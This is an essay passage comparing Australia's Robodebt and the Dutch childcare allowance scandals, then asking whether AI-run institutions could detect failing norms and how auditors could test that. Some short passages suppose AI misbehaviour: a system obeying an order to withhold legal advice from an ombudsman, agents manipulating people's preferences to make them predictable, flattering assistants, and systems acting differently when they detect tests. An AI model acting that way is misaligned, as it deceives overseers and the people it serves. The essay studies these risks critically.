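Officials in Australia and the Netherlands kept running automated benefit systems for years after people had warned them of the harm. Australian officials, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe. Dutch officials made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small mistakes. Public inquiries later established who had known about the harm and when, so we can see whether each government failed to detect the harm, attribute it to the norm, or revise the norm.

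Neither case involved an AI-run institution, one in which AI systems make most decisions and people no longer do the work or review it. Robodebt used simple rules to divide and compare numbers. The Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the ones it selected. In both countries, the people in charge made the decisive errors by choosing the norm and keeping it when others told them about its effects.

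### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight, so that they get help when they have little or no income. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with the annual figures their employers gave the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to treat a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

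Under Robodebt, the norm was that people had to disprove a discrepancy or repay a debt calculated from an average. The system divided the income an employer reported evenly among the fortnights in the reported period, which was often the whole year. If the average was more than a person could earn without losing benefit, the department claimed it had overpaid her and added a 10 per cent penalty.

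Suppose a student has no work and claims benefits for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then stops claiming and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$300 that a person earns in a fortnight. The student was entitled to everything she received. But her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$100 for each fortnight she claimed. She would get a demand for A$1,300 and a penalty of A$130.

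She might need payslips from five years earlier to clear herself, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The government wanted to save money on staff as well as recover debts. It announced the scheme in May 2015 as the main part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

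### What officials knew before the launch

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services also tested averaging that year. In just over 95 per cent of cases, averaging produced a different debt from the one staff calculated by hand, so the norm had failed a test before the government adopted it.

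Social Services said the scheme would need new legislation. Human Services officials responded by removing any mention of averaging from the proposal, and cabinet was told that there would be no change in how the department assessed income. The commission found that one senior official had deliberately set out to mislead cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared.

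The department had another warning in 2015, when it tried to contact 2,600 people in a pilot and about 60 per cent did not respond. The scheme depended on people correcting the figures, so the department would often average their income without having heard from them. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had seen the problem in her own work, told her supervisor and others that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, and the commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

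### The public outcry and the tribunal rulings

The online system went into full operation in September 2016. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those the system had dealt with.

Journalists reported that people were first learning of debts from debt collectors, and that a young man had killed himself. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a cause of the errors. People outside the government had detected the harm and attributed it to the right norm within about three months of the launch.

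The department had reported that about 80 per cent of its first letters in late 2016 led to a debt. Critics took this to mean that 20 per cent of the letters were wrong, which the department denied. The true share was probably higher. Most of the debts came from averaging, so the number of debts could not show how many people really owed money.

Ministers insisted they were recovering taxpayers' money, and the government used the media to attack people who complained. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the available information. For years afterwards, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

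People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 tribunal members made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but it left two of the questions unanswered and did not attend. Its lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, yet the department went on averaging other people's incomes and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. Carney told The Canberra Times, in *Like reading your own obituary*, that he had known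 almost from the beginning that he was right and that the issue was simple.

The department's usual practice was to do what the tribunal ordered in each case and otherwise ignore the decision. It defended this by pointing out that some tribunal members accepted averaging. But about four in five of the decisions that Kyrou counts went against the department, and it could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department thus corrected individual debts to avoid revising the norm that produced them.

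### How Robodebt ended

In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the advice finalised, and nobody acted on it. The following year two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. But the government also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September 2019 he said that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect.

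On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Recipients started a class action the same day. After the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the class action, the government agreed in May 2020 to refund what people had paid and cancel the unpaid debts. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the refunds came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts totalled A$1.751 billion. The government settled the class action in November 2020.

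The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted departments that automate decisions to explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules. These changes would make it easier to trace a harm to its cause, since Robodebt's notices had not explained how the department calculated the debts. The Australian Government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle.

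In March 2024, Kyrou described a bill to replace the tribunal. It required the new body to publish decisions with important legal conclusions and its president to report systemic problems to ministers. He would like to think that under these requirements the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department might still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle, which is close to what it tried in the first court case.

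### The Dutch childcare allowance

In 2005 the Dutch government introduced an allowance to help parents pay for childcare. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they paid less than their full share or made an administrative error, such as leaving out a signature, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, calls this the "all or nothing" approach.

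If a mother received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €11,000, she was supposed to pay the other €1,000 herself. If she paid only €600, this norm required her to repay the full €10,000, although she had already spent it on childcare. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

Parents could ask for a repayment plan suited to their means unless the tax administration thought they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Parents accused of either had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments and could lose their cars or homes if they failed. Officials made this accusation against between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample of cases and found the accusation unjustified by current criteria in 94 per cent of them. These figures do not give the total number affected, because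 they leave out parents who had to repay a full year's allowance without this accusation.

The law did not explicitly require the all-or-nothing approach. In 2004 advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the tax administration to apply the rules mechanically. In 2009 the government's own lawyer, the State Advocate, advised that the administration could reclaim less than the full amount and should judge each case on its merits. He thought the strict reading was "arguable". The administration chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, which is also the highest court for such cases, upheld it.

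Automation was used mainly to select cases. A self-learning model used examples of correct and incorrect applications, and several dozen indicators, to pick out suspicious ones for staff to check. One indicator drew on nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use had involved discrimination. Officials also targeted childcare organisations they suspected of fraud, and stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before examining them individually. The 2020 inquiry was not asked to investigate risk profiles, so its findings do not show how many parents came under suspicion because of the model.

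### Seven years of Dutch warnings

In late 2012 officials advised Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, against reclaiming every year's allowance from parents in one case because the consequences would be so severe. Weekers wanted to collect only the contributions the parents had not paid. After the Council of State upheld full recovery, his officials told him he had no other legal option, and he accepted this.

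Over the next two years, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules, and victims wrote to the minister, Lodewijk Asscher. In late 2014 the tax administration itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which would have been €400 for the mother in the example. Officials at Social Affairs, who were responsible for childcare policy, did not want the change, and neither ministry's political leaders pursued it.

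Senior tax officials also knew that stopping allowances by group would harm innocent parents. They assumed that about 80 per cent of a group were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not, but had no data for these figures. In 2015 they noted that they should raise the "dilemma" with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared.

In March 2017 the technical coordinator of the benefits department sent its managers a memo about a case known as CAF 11. The department had stopped the allowances of several hundred families and still treated them as suspects, although investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation. In the memo, the coordinator set out the department's errors and argued for compensation. The managers decided to keep investigating the parents one by one before offering them anything. They did not report the memo to the junior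 minister, and the public saw it only in autumn 2020, after repeated questions from members of parliament.

The National Ombudsman independently recommended apologies and compensation in August 2017. A month later, junior minister Eric Wiebes told parliament in writing that there was no evidence parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called this answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, at first thought CAF 11 was an isolated case that officials had dealt with.

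Officials re-examined the basis of the case after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws asked about it. In June 2019 Snel learned that it had been wrong to see the parents as potential fraudsters. Members of parliament also kept asking about the case, and DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) names Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt as two of the families' leading political supporters. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its earlier position, and on 25 December the government began setting allowances in proportion to the costs parents had paid.

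By then 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11 had received compensation, but the government still had to compensate people in the many other cases. In February 2024, DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. One couple was still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

### Where each government failed

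| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Early internal warning | Late 2014: lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | Late 2012: officials warn of severe consequences for parents |
| Finding set aside | March 2017: tribunal ruling | March 2017: internal memo |
| Norm revised | November 2019 | December 2019 |
| Time from warning to revision | About 5 years | About 7 years |

In Australia the failure was mainly in revising the scheme. Some officials knew before the launch that averaging produced wrong debts, and the tribunal explained why. Many recipients could not have worked out the cause from their letters, but by early 2017 others had identified it. The department had the information it needed and hid it from the people who could have used it to end the scheme.

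In the Netherlands, ministers also attributed the harm to the wrong cause. Their officials presented the complaints as cases of fraud, and the ministers saw them as separate incidents, so neither group had to ask whether the all-or-nothing norm was at fault. The regular reports they received covered targets and totals but not what happened to the parents. Even officials who blamed the norm could not easily change it, because one ministry carried out the policy, another was responsible for it, and the court had approved the strict reading.

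Courts had opposite effects in the two countries. In Australia, two recipients' lawsuits forced the government to give up averaging. In the Netherlands, the highest court supported the norm for years, and parents, journalists, the Ombudsman and members of parliament pressed for change before the court reversed its position. An institution that relies on judges to tell it when a norm has failed may therefore wait a long time. Officials in both countries acted under pressure, as Niebuhr would have expected, from a lawsuit they expected to lose in Australia and a political crisis in the Netherlands.

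### How much automation was to blame

Some people think policy and law were at fault and automation mattered little. Anton van den Hengel, the director of an Australian AI research centre, argues in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023) that Robodebt's problems came from human decisions, which automation only applied on a larger scale. A second Dutch inquiry supports a similar view of the childcare scandal. It found in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

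The order of events supports this reading. The Dutch tax administration adopted the all-or-nothing approach in 2009, before it had the computer system for checking applications on a large scale. In Australia, the department had already greatly increased its use of averaging through a manual programme that began in July 2015, a year before the online system. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before each averaged debt, but the department went on raising unlawful debts for more than two years, since a clerk who divides a student's annual income by 26 gets the same wrong answer as a computer.

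Automation sped up a bad policy and also removed a check on it. Robodebt's designers wanted to save the cost of having staff telephone recipients and employers, but the department had used those calls to find out when a discrepancy was innocent. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports a similar loss in the Netherlands, where the second inquiry found that digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help in completing forms, while stricter laws led officials to punish their mistakes more harshly.

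Automation also made Robodebt's failure easier to see from outside the department. Hardly anyone outside noticed the errors while the department was testing the online system on about 1,000 people, but they became national news within months after it began sending 20,000 letters a week. Taylor, who worked inside the department, had found the problem earlier and from far fewer cases, because her job was to work out whether people owed the money.

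## Whether an AI-run institution could register a norm's failure

In an AI-run institution, no person would do or review the casework that let Colleen Taylor notice Robodebt's errors. The institution would need another way to detect harm, trace it to the norm that caused it, and revise that norm.

### How much AI decides today

Probably no large public body or company is AI-run in this sense yet. At the start of 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms had handed AI only a small share of their decisions, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that people still guided most economic activity.

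The United Arab Emirates has some of the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. In a statement quoted in Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, he said that such systems could act "without human intervention" and would "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time".

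How much this leaves to AI depends on what counts toward the half. The strategy the Cabinet approved in November 2026 covers operations "supported by Agentic AI", according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. That could include an official who uses AI to draft letters. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says half is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

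The UAE government also wants AI to help revise its laws. In April 2025 the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the new system will track the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes. A white paper of January 2026 describes the planned system as a "digital twin", a live copy of the country's laws and how they operate. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* reports that the system would also simulate the economic and social effects of the amendments it proposes. Officials say AI will assist legislators, not replace them. The National (2025) reported that an AI system would also become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026.

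Dewey would have approved of checking laws daily against their consequences. What the government learns will depend on which consequences it measures. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, the system would monitor a new law "against defined metrics". It could therefore easily miss a harm that nobody had thought to define. The care home's managers would have considered their escort rule a success if they had looked only at falls and complaints.

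The targets in the strategy for agentic AI have a similar weakness. WAM reports that the government wants to cut the time its operations take by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its outputs by 90 per cent. But officials can apply a harmful norm quickly and accurately. A Dutch official who reclaimed €10,000 from a mother who had underpaid by €400 would have applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly.

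It may also be difficult to attribute harm to a particular law if the laws change fast. According to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026), a minister said that the UAE had changed 90 per cent of its laws in four years. If a family's income falls during such a period, dozens of changes could be responsible. Daily measurements would show when the income fell, but someone would still need to compare the family with others who lived under different laws to find the cause.

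### What AI could do better than officials

The housing association could afford to interview 400 of its 10,000 tenants. With AI it could interview all of them, in their own languages, and ask follow-up questions. It would hear from tenants in damp flats who never write letters. Some might admit things to a machine that they would be ashamed to tell an official. Others would assume, perhaps correctly, that the landlord reads every word.

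People could also describe harms that don't fit the headings on a form. The UAE plans to introduce an assistant called Mira in March 2027 that will let people tell the government what they need in their own words. Carmita Wood had to put "personal reasons" on her benefits claim, but she might have told such an assistant what had happened. The assistant would need to do more than complete her claim, though, because somebody would have to want to know why a number of women in one workplace had resigned for "personal reasons".

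An AI could find patterns that no clerk can see. The boy's cough is recorded in his doctor's notes, the mould in a repairs file, and his mother's debt in the rent accounts. A system with access to all three might find that children cough more in homes where the association has refused repairs. That would be strong evidence against the repairs rule, but the association would have to read children's medical records to get it, and tenants who learned of this might stop telling their doctors about the mould.

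A system could also compare hundreds of housing associations with different rules. But associations choose their rules partly on the basis of things like how poor their tenants are, so the comparison could mistake the effects of poverty for the effects of a rule. AI makes it easier to analyse many trials, but someone still has to design them so that the results show whether a rule works.

An AI system also has no promotion to lose by reporting bad news, such as the results of Robodebt's pilot, which a manager kept from the head of the department. But the department would choose what the system reports and to whom. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system perfectly aligned with the intentions of the organisation running it can still do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. If Australian officials had told such a system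 to keep the legal advice from the Ombudsman, it would have done so.

In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found much the same themes as officials did. This suggests that AI can sort the responses people submit, but the trial did not cover people who submitted nothing.

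Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested AI as a mediator. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, the participants ranked and criticised them, and the model revised the winning statement. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected minority criticisms as well as the majority's view.

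That is a modest advantage over human mediators, but it is less clear that the method would help the mother in the damp flat. The participants had nothing to fear from the researchers and wanted a statement that the group could accept. The mother needs someone to find out whether the repairs rule made her son ill, and a statement that most tenants could accept might omit his illness or its cause.

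If AI did all these things well, it would help most with detecting harm and tracing its cause. An institution may become much better at finding failures without becoming more willing to correct them. Australian officials, for example, kept using averaging for years even though they knew it produced wrong debts.

### Why an institution might detect a failure and do nothing

Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen to whole societies. Their argument goes roughly like this:

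1. Governments, economies and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because these systems need people's work and thought in order to function.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
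4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to influence what happens, or even to meet their basic needs.

The second step matters most for registering a norm's failure. People rarely notice their implicit influence because no society has yet had to do without it. Former slaves in the American South had this influence when they refused to work in gangs, since a planter who wanted a crop had to offer them something else. If he had owned machines that could pick cotton, he could have recorded their objections in detail without offering them anything.

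Institutions depend on their own staff in the same way. A government that wants to enforce a cruel rule needs clerks to apply it, and some will object, leak documents, work slowly or resign. Such resistance is not a reliable protection, since Taylor's objections did not stop Robodebt, but an AI-run institution would lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that raises most of its money by taxing the profits of AI companies. Such a state would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented, because it would no longer depend on their labour for revenue.

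One can object that people often influence governments without doing any work for them, as pensioners do by voting. Many of Robodebt's victims were unemployed, and two of the victims took the government to court and forced it to give up averaging. Kulveit and colleagues would answer with their fifth step, that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to weaken such protections. That is possible, but how far it would go depends on the country's laws and on whether people defend them in time.

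Governments funded mainly by oil may be the closest historical comparison, because they also need less from their citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. The comparison therefore gives the argument some support, but researchers disagree about whether the effect exists.

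The argument also depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped early, institutions would still need people for some work, and those people would keep some of their influence.

The second step is useful for judging a particular institution because it gives a reason to ask what the institution would lose if the people it harms stopped cooperating. Measuring those people's income and contentment won't settle that question. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of their scenario in which people live comfortably on redistributed profits while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. These people would say in a survey that they were satisfied, even though they might no longer be able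 to change a norm they came to dislike.

### When people's beliefs come back to them

An AI-run institution might not even detect a harm if people got their opinions about the harm from the institution's own AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop of this kind, in which language models learn from what people write and prefer, people pick up beliefs from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write.

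Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making her own measurements, which are imprecise but right on average. She tells the AI what she believes, and the AI tells everyone what the group believes. She treats this as new evidence, although it already includes her own earlier opinion. She in effect counts her opinion twice and reports it back with more confidence, and the AI passes the extra confidence on to the others.

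Whether the group ends up believing something false depends on three numbers:

> (number of users) × (weight the AI gives each user's belief) × (weight each user gives the AI's belief)

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the group is certain to settle on a false value if it is more than 1. With 100 users and weights of only 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.

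Each user's evidence from her own measurements grows steadily, but the confidence the group feeds back to its members grows exponentially. As a result, whatever the early measurements happened to suggest soon outweighs anything the users observe later.

The result depends heavily on how much weight the AI gives each user as the group grows. In the example, adding users raises the product because the AI gives each newcomer the same weight it already gave everyone else. If the AI instead takes an average, each user's weight shrinks as the group grows. With 100 users, each would have a weight of 0.01, and the product would equal the weight that users give the AI. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets bigger, so the condition need not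 hold for large groups.

They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all simulated by one small language model. The agents' starting opinions on four questions, such as whether a falling population is good for the young, came from an internet forum. The same model also acted as an authority, which sent back a summary of all the opinions. In one run, about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, because one model filled every role and had instructions about how far to trust the authority.

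The evidence from actual users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases diversity increased over time. The timing fits their hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users, or the same users may start using it for different tasks. People can also write about a narrower range of concepts without believing anything false.

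The loop is still worth guarding against in an institution, because it would be hard to notice from inside. Suppose most tenants with mould once blamed themselves for drying laundry indoors. The association's assistant learns this, and when the mother asks about her son's room, it tells her that laundry is the usual cause. She accepts this and repeats it when the association's AI interviews her. The association could then interview all 10,000 tenants and find almost complete agreement on the wrong explanation, which would be little better evidence than a single interview if they had all got their answer from the assistant.

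A damp meter would be a better test, because its reading doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Qiu and colleagues likewise mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could work against lock-in. An institution could also ask new tenants what they think is wrong before they use the assistant.

### Asking simulated people

An institution might also save time by asking a language model how people would respond to a norm. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. On a long-running American survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Because people often change their answers,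 the share that the simulations got right was lower than 85 per cent.

Simulations seem to do worse when the model is given only the group a person belongs to. *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When a model was prompted to answer as a member of a group, its answers were often like those outsiders would give about that group, and they varied less than the answers of real members.

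This flattening could hide the people a norm harms. The repairs rule harms 2,000 of the association's tenants, or 20 per cent. A simulation that gave the typical answer for every tenant, that the rule causes her no trouble, would be right 80 per cent of the time but would identify none of those 2,000. So an institution that uses simulated tenants should report how many of the harmed tenants the simulation identified, as well as how often it was right.

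People often mispredict how they will feel about living under a norm, and even a better simulation, if based on an interview from before the trial, can at best repeat their mistake. Simulated people are useful for what Dewey called dramatic rehearsal, since they may suggest objections the managers had not imagined. But they do not live under the norm, so their approval is not a result of the trial.

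### Inferring what people want from what they do

An institution could instead infer people's preferences from what they choose. This has the advantage that real people make the choices, which may reveal things they would not say in an interview.

Edelman and colleagues argue that a record of choices reflects everything that influenced them, including addiction, impulse and social pressure. A person who puts her career before her family looks the same in the record whether she is ambitious or her employer is pushing her. They give the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. If she starts scrolling compulsively, all these figures may improve.

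In an AI-run institution, the system that infers people's preferences may also have helped to produce them. Suppose an AI schedules the care home's escorts and estimates demand for outings from how often residents ask to go out. Residents who have waited 40 minutes for a nurse ask less often, so the system predicts less demand and schedules fewer escorts. The waits then get longer and requests fall further. After a few months hardly anyone asks, so the system predicts the number of requests almost perfectly.

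This can happen without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable, since predictable people are easier to satisfy. When a system's predictions improve, someone should check whether it has learned more about people or people have become easier to predict. In the care home, the managers could double the escorts for two weeks without telling the scheduling system why. A sharp rise in requests would mean that residents had wanted to go out all along.

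### AI that changes as norms change

Developers could also try to build AI that keeps up as people's values change. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled what happens when everyone has a personal AI assistant. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it as she changes. By acting on that record, it also pulls her back toward the values she used to hold. Meanwhile, her circumstances change, and she learns from experience which values would suit them better.

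In the simplest version, there is one user and one assistant, and circumstances change at a steady rate. The user then falls behind her circumstances by

> (1 / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*) steps.

Here *w* is how fast she learns from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her toward its record, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates the record. The assistant's record falls behind the user herself by 1 / *λ* steps. With *w* set to 0.05, the value the researchers used in most simulations, these formulas give the following results:

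| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Updating speed (*λ*) | User behind circumstances | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 2 steps |

Raising the pull from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the user three times as far behind, but the assistant agrees with her as closely as before. So a company that checked only whether its assistants matched their users' values would miss the problem. Tomašev and colleagues call it a trust trap when people keep using an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both are out of date. In one of their simulations of a sudden, extreme change, users with weak assistants recovered quickly, while those with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. A flattering assistant would make the trap harder to escape, because users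 would overestimate how well it understood them.

The last row of the table shows that updating faster helps, and Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt. But they assume in their model that some set of values suits people's circumstances best and that experience leads people toward it. In a slave society, a person might fit her circumstances best by accepting slavery. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that she should accept it, and they note that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity.

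An assistant that quickly updates its record of a user's values would soon note that a care home resident prefers to stay in, whether she had come to enjoy reading or had given up hope of a walk. To tell whether a norm has failed, the system must therefore track people's values and also find out why they change.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to make that distinction. They propose "thick models of value", which record people's values together with their reasons for holding them. A system could then treat a change the person would endorse on reflection differently from one caused by pressure or manipulation. The approach is close to what Dewey wanted from appraisal, but they describe it as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A resigned resident may have reasons too, such as that walks are tiring at her age, so someone would still have to offer her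 a walk.

### How to test an AI-run institution

An institution's claim that it would register a failing norm is itself a hypothesis. Outsiders could test it in four ways, none of which should rely on the institution's own AI.

The auditors interview a random sample of the people who live under a norm, take measurements where they can, and compare the results with the institution's estimate of how many people the norm harms. If the auditors find that the norm harms 20 per cent of tenants and the institution's AI has reported 1 per cent, the AI is failing to detect most of the people harmed, however many conversations it has had.

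If the two estimates agree, that is good evidence that the institution detects common harms, but weaker evidence that it detects rare ones. If 400 interviews find no harmed tenants, as many as 75 of 10,000 tenants could still be harmed. The interviews can also miss people who have adapted to a harm or who learned from the institution's AI to blame themselves. They also don't show whether anyone would act on the results.

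The auditors can replay a past failure by giving the system the records of an old case up to a certain date and checking whether it identifies the norm that failed. For Robodebt, the records might stop at January 2017. The system should identify the averaging of people's incomes as the fault, not just report that many recipients fail to answer letters. The auditors should also include cases where people complained about a norm that was working well, because otherwise a system that labelled every norm a failure would get full marks.

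Famous cases make poor tests. A language model's training data probably includes material about Robodebt, so the model may recognise the case and repeat the Royal Commission's conclusions. Changing the names and figures helps a little, but obscure cases are better.

A replay also gives the system evidence that it might not have in practice. People like Taylor wrote many of the warnings in Robodebt's records because they were doing the work. An institution where no people do that work might have no such warnings. The auditors should therefore run each replay again without the staff's warnings. If the system finds the failure only when the warnings are included, it cannot adequately replace the staff who wrote them.

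In a planted-fault test, auditors put a harmful norm into a copy of the system and invent people for it to deal with, such as a student who worked for only half the year. Because the auditors know what each person is owed, they know exactly how much harm the norm does and can time how long the system takes to report it. They should include norms that improve the usual figures, like the escort rule that reduced falls by keeping residents indoors. They could also send the same complaint once as a tenant in arrears and once as a doctor, to see whether the system gives both equal weight.

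Planting faults in invented cases is the best test of whether the system can trace harm to its cause, because in real cases people may never agree on the cause. But even if the system found all 20 planted faults, it might still miss about one in seven faults of the same kind. It may do worse with harms the auditors did not think of, or behave differently if it can tell that the people are invented. The auditors also have no way to invent a student's experience of living with the debt, although they can invent her payslips.

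The auditors look for evidence that people harmed by a norm have forced the institution to change it. They need to check that the institution changed the norm for everyone, and did not just correct individual cases as Robodebt's administrators did. If there is no such example, the institution could agree to a drill in which an independent tribunal orders it, without warning, to suspend a minor rule. The auditors then check whether it has stopped applying the rule in all cases by the deadline.

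An AI-run institution might do well here, because changing a line of software is quicker than retraining thousands of clerks. But its owners could change the line back just as quickly, so the auditors should return a few months later. They should also find out what would happen if the institution refused to obey. A court might fine it, voters might remove the people in charge, or customers might leave. UAE residents do not elect the Cabinet, so an auditor there would need to look for another power, such as a court that could suspend a rule.

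If an AI system has no identifiable owner, there may be nobody for a court to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship when its owners are out of reach. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or stop its software from running. This would compensate victims and might end the harm, but it would lead to a better norm only if somebody then had the job of writing one and the people affected had a say in it.

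Passing this test would not show that people use their power wisely, and they might lose that power later, especially if it came from work that AI then took over. The auditors would therefore have to repeat the test as the institution replaced more of its staff with AI. Good results on the other three tests could not make up for failing this one.
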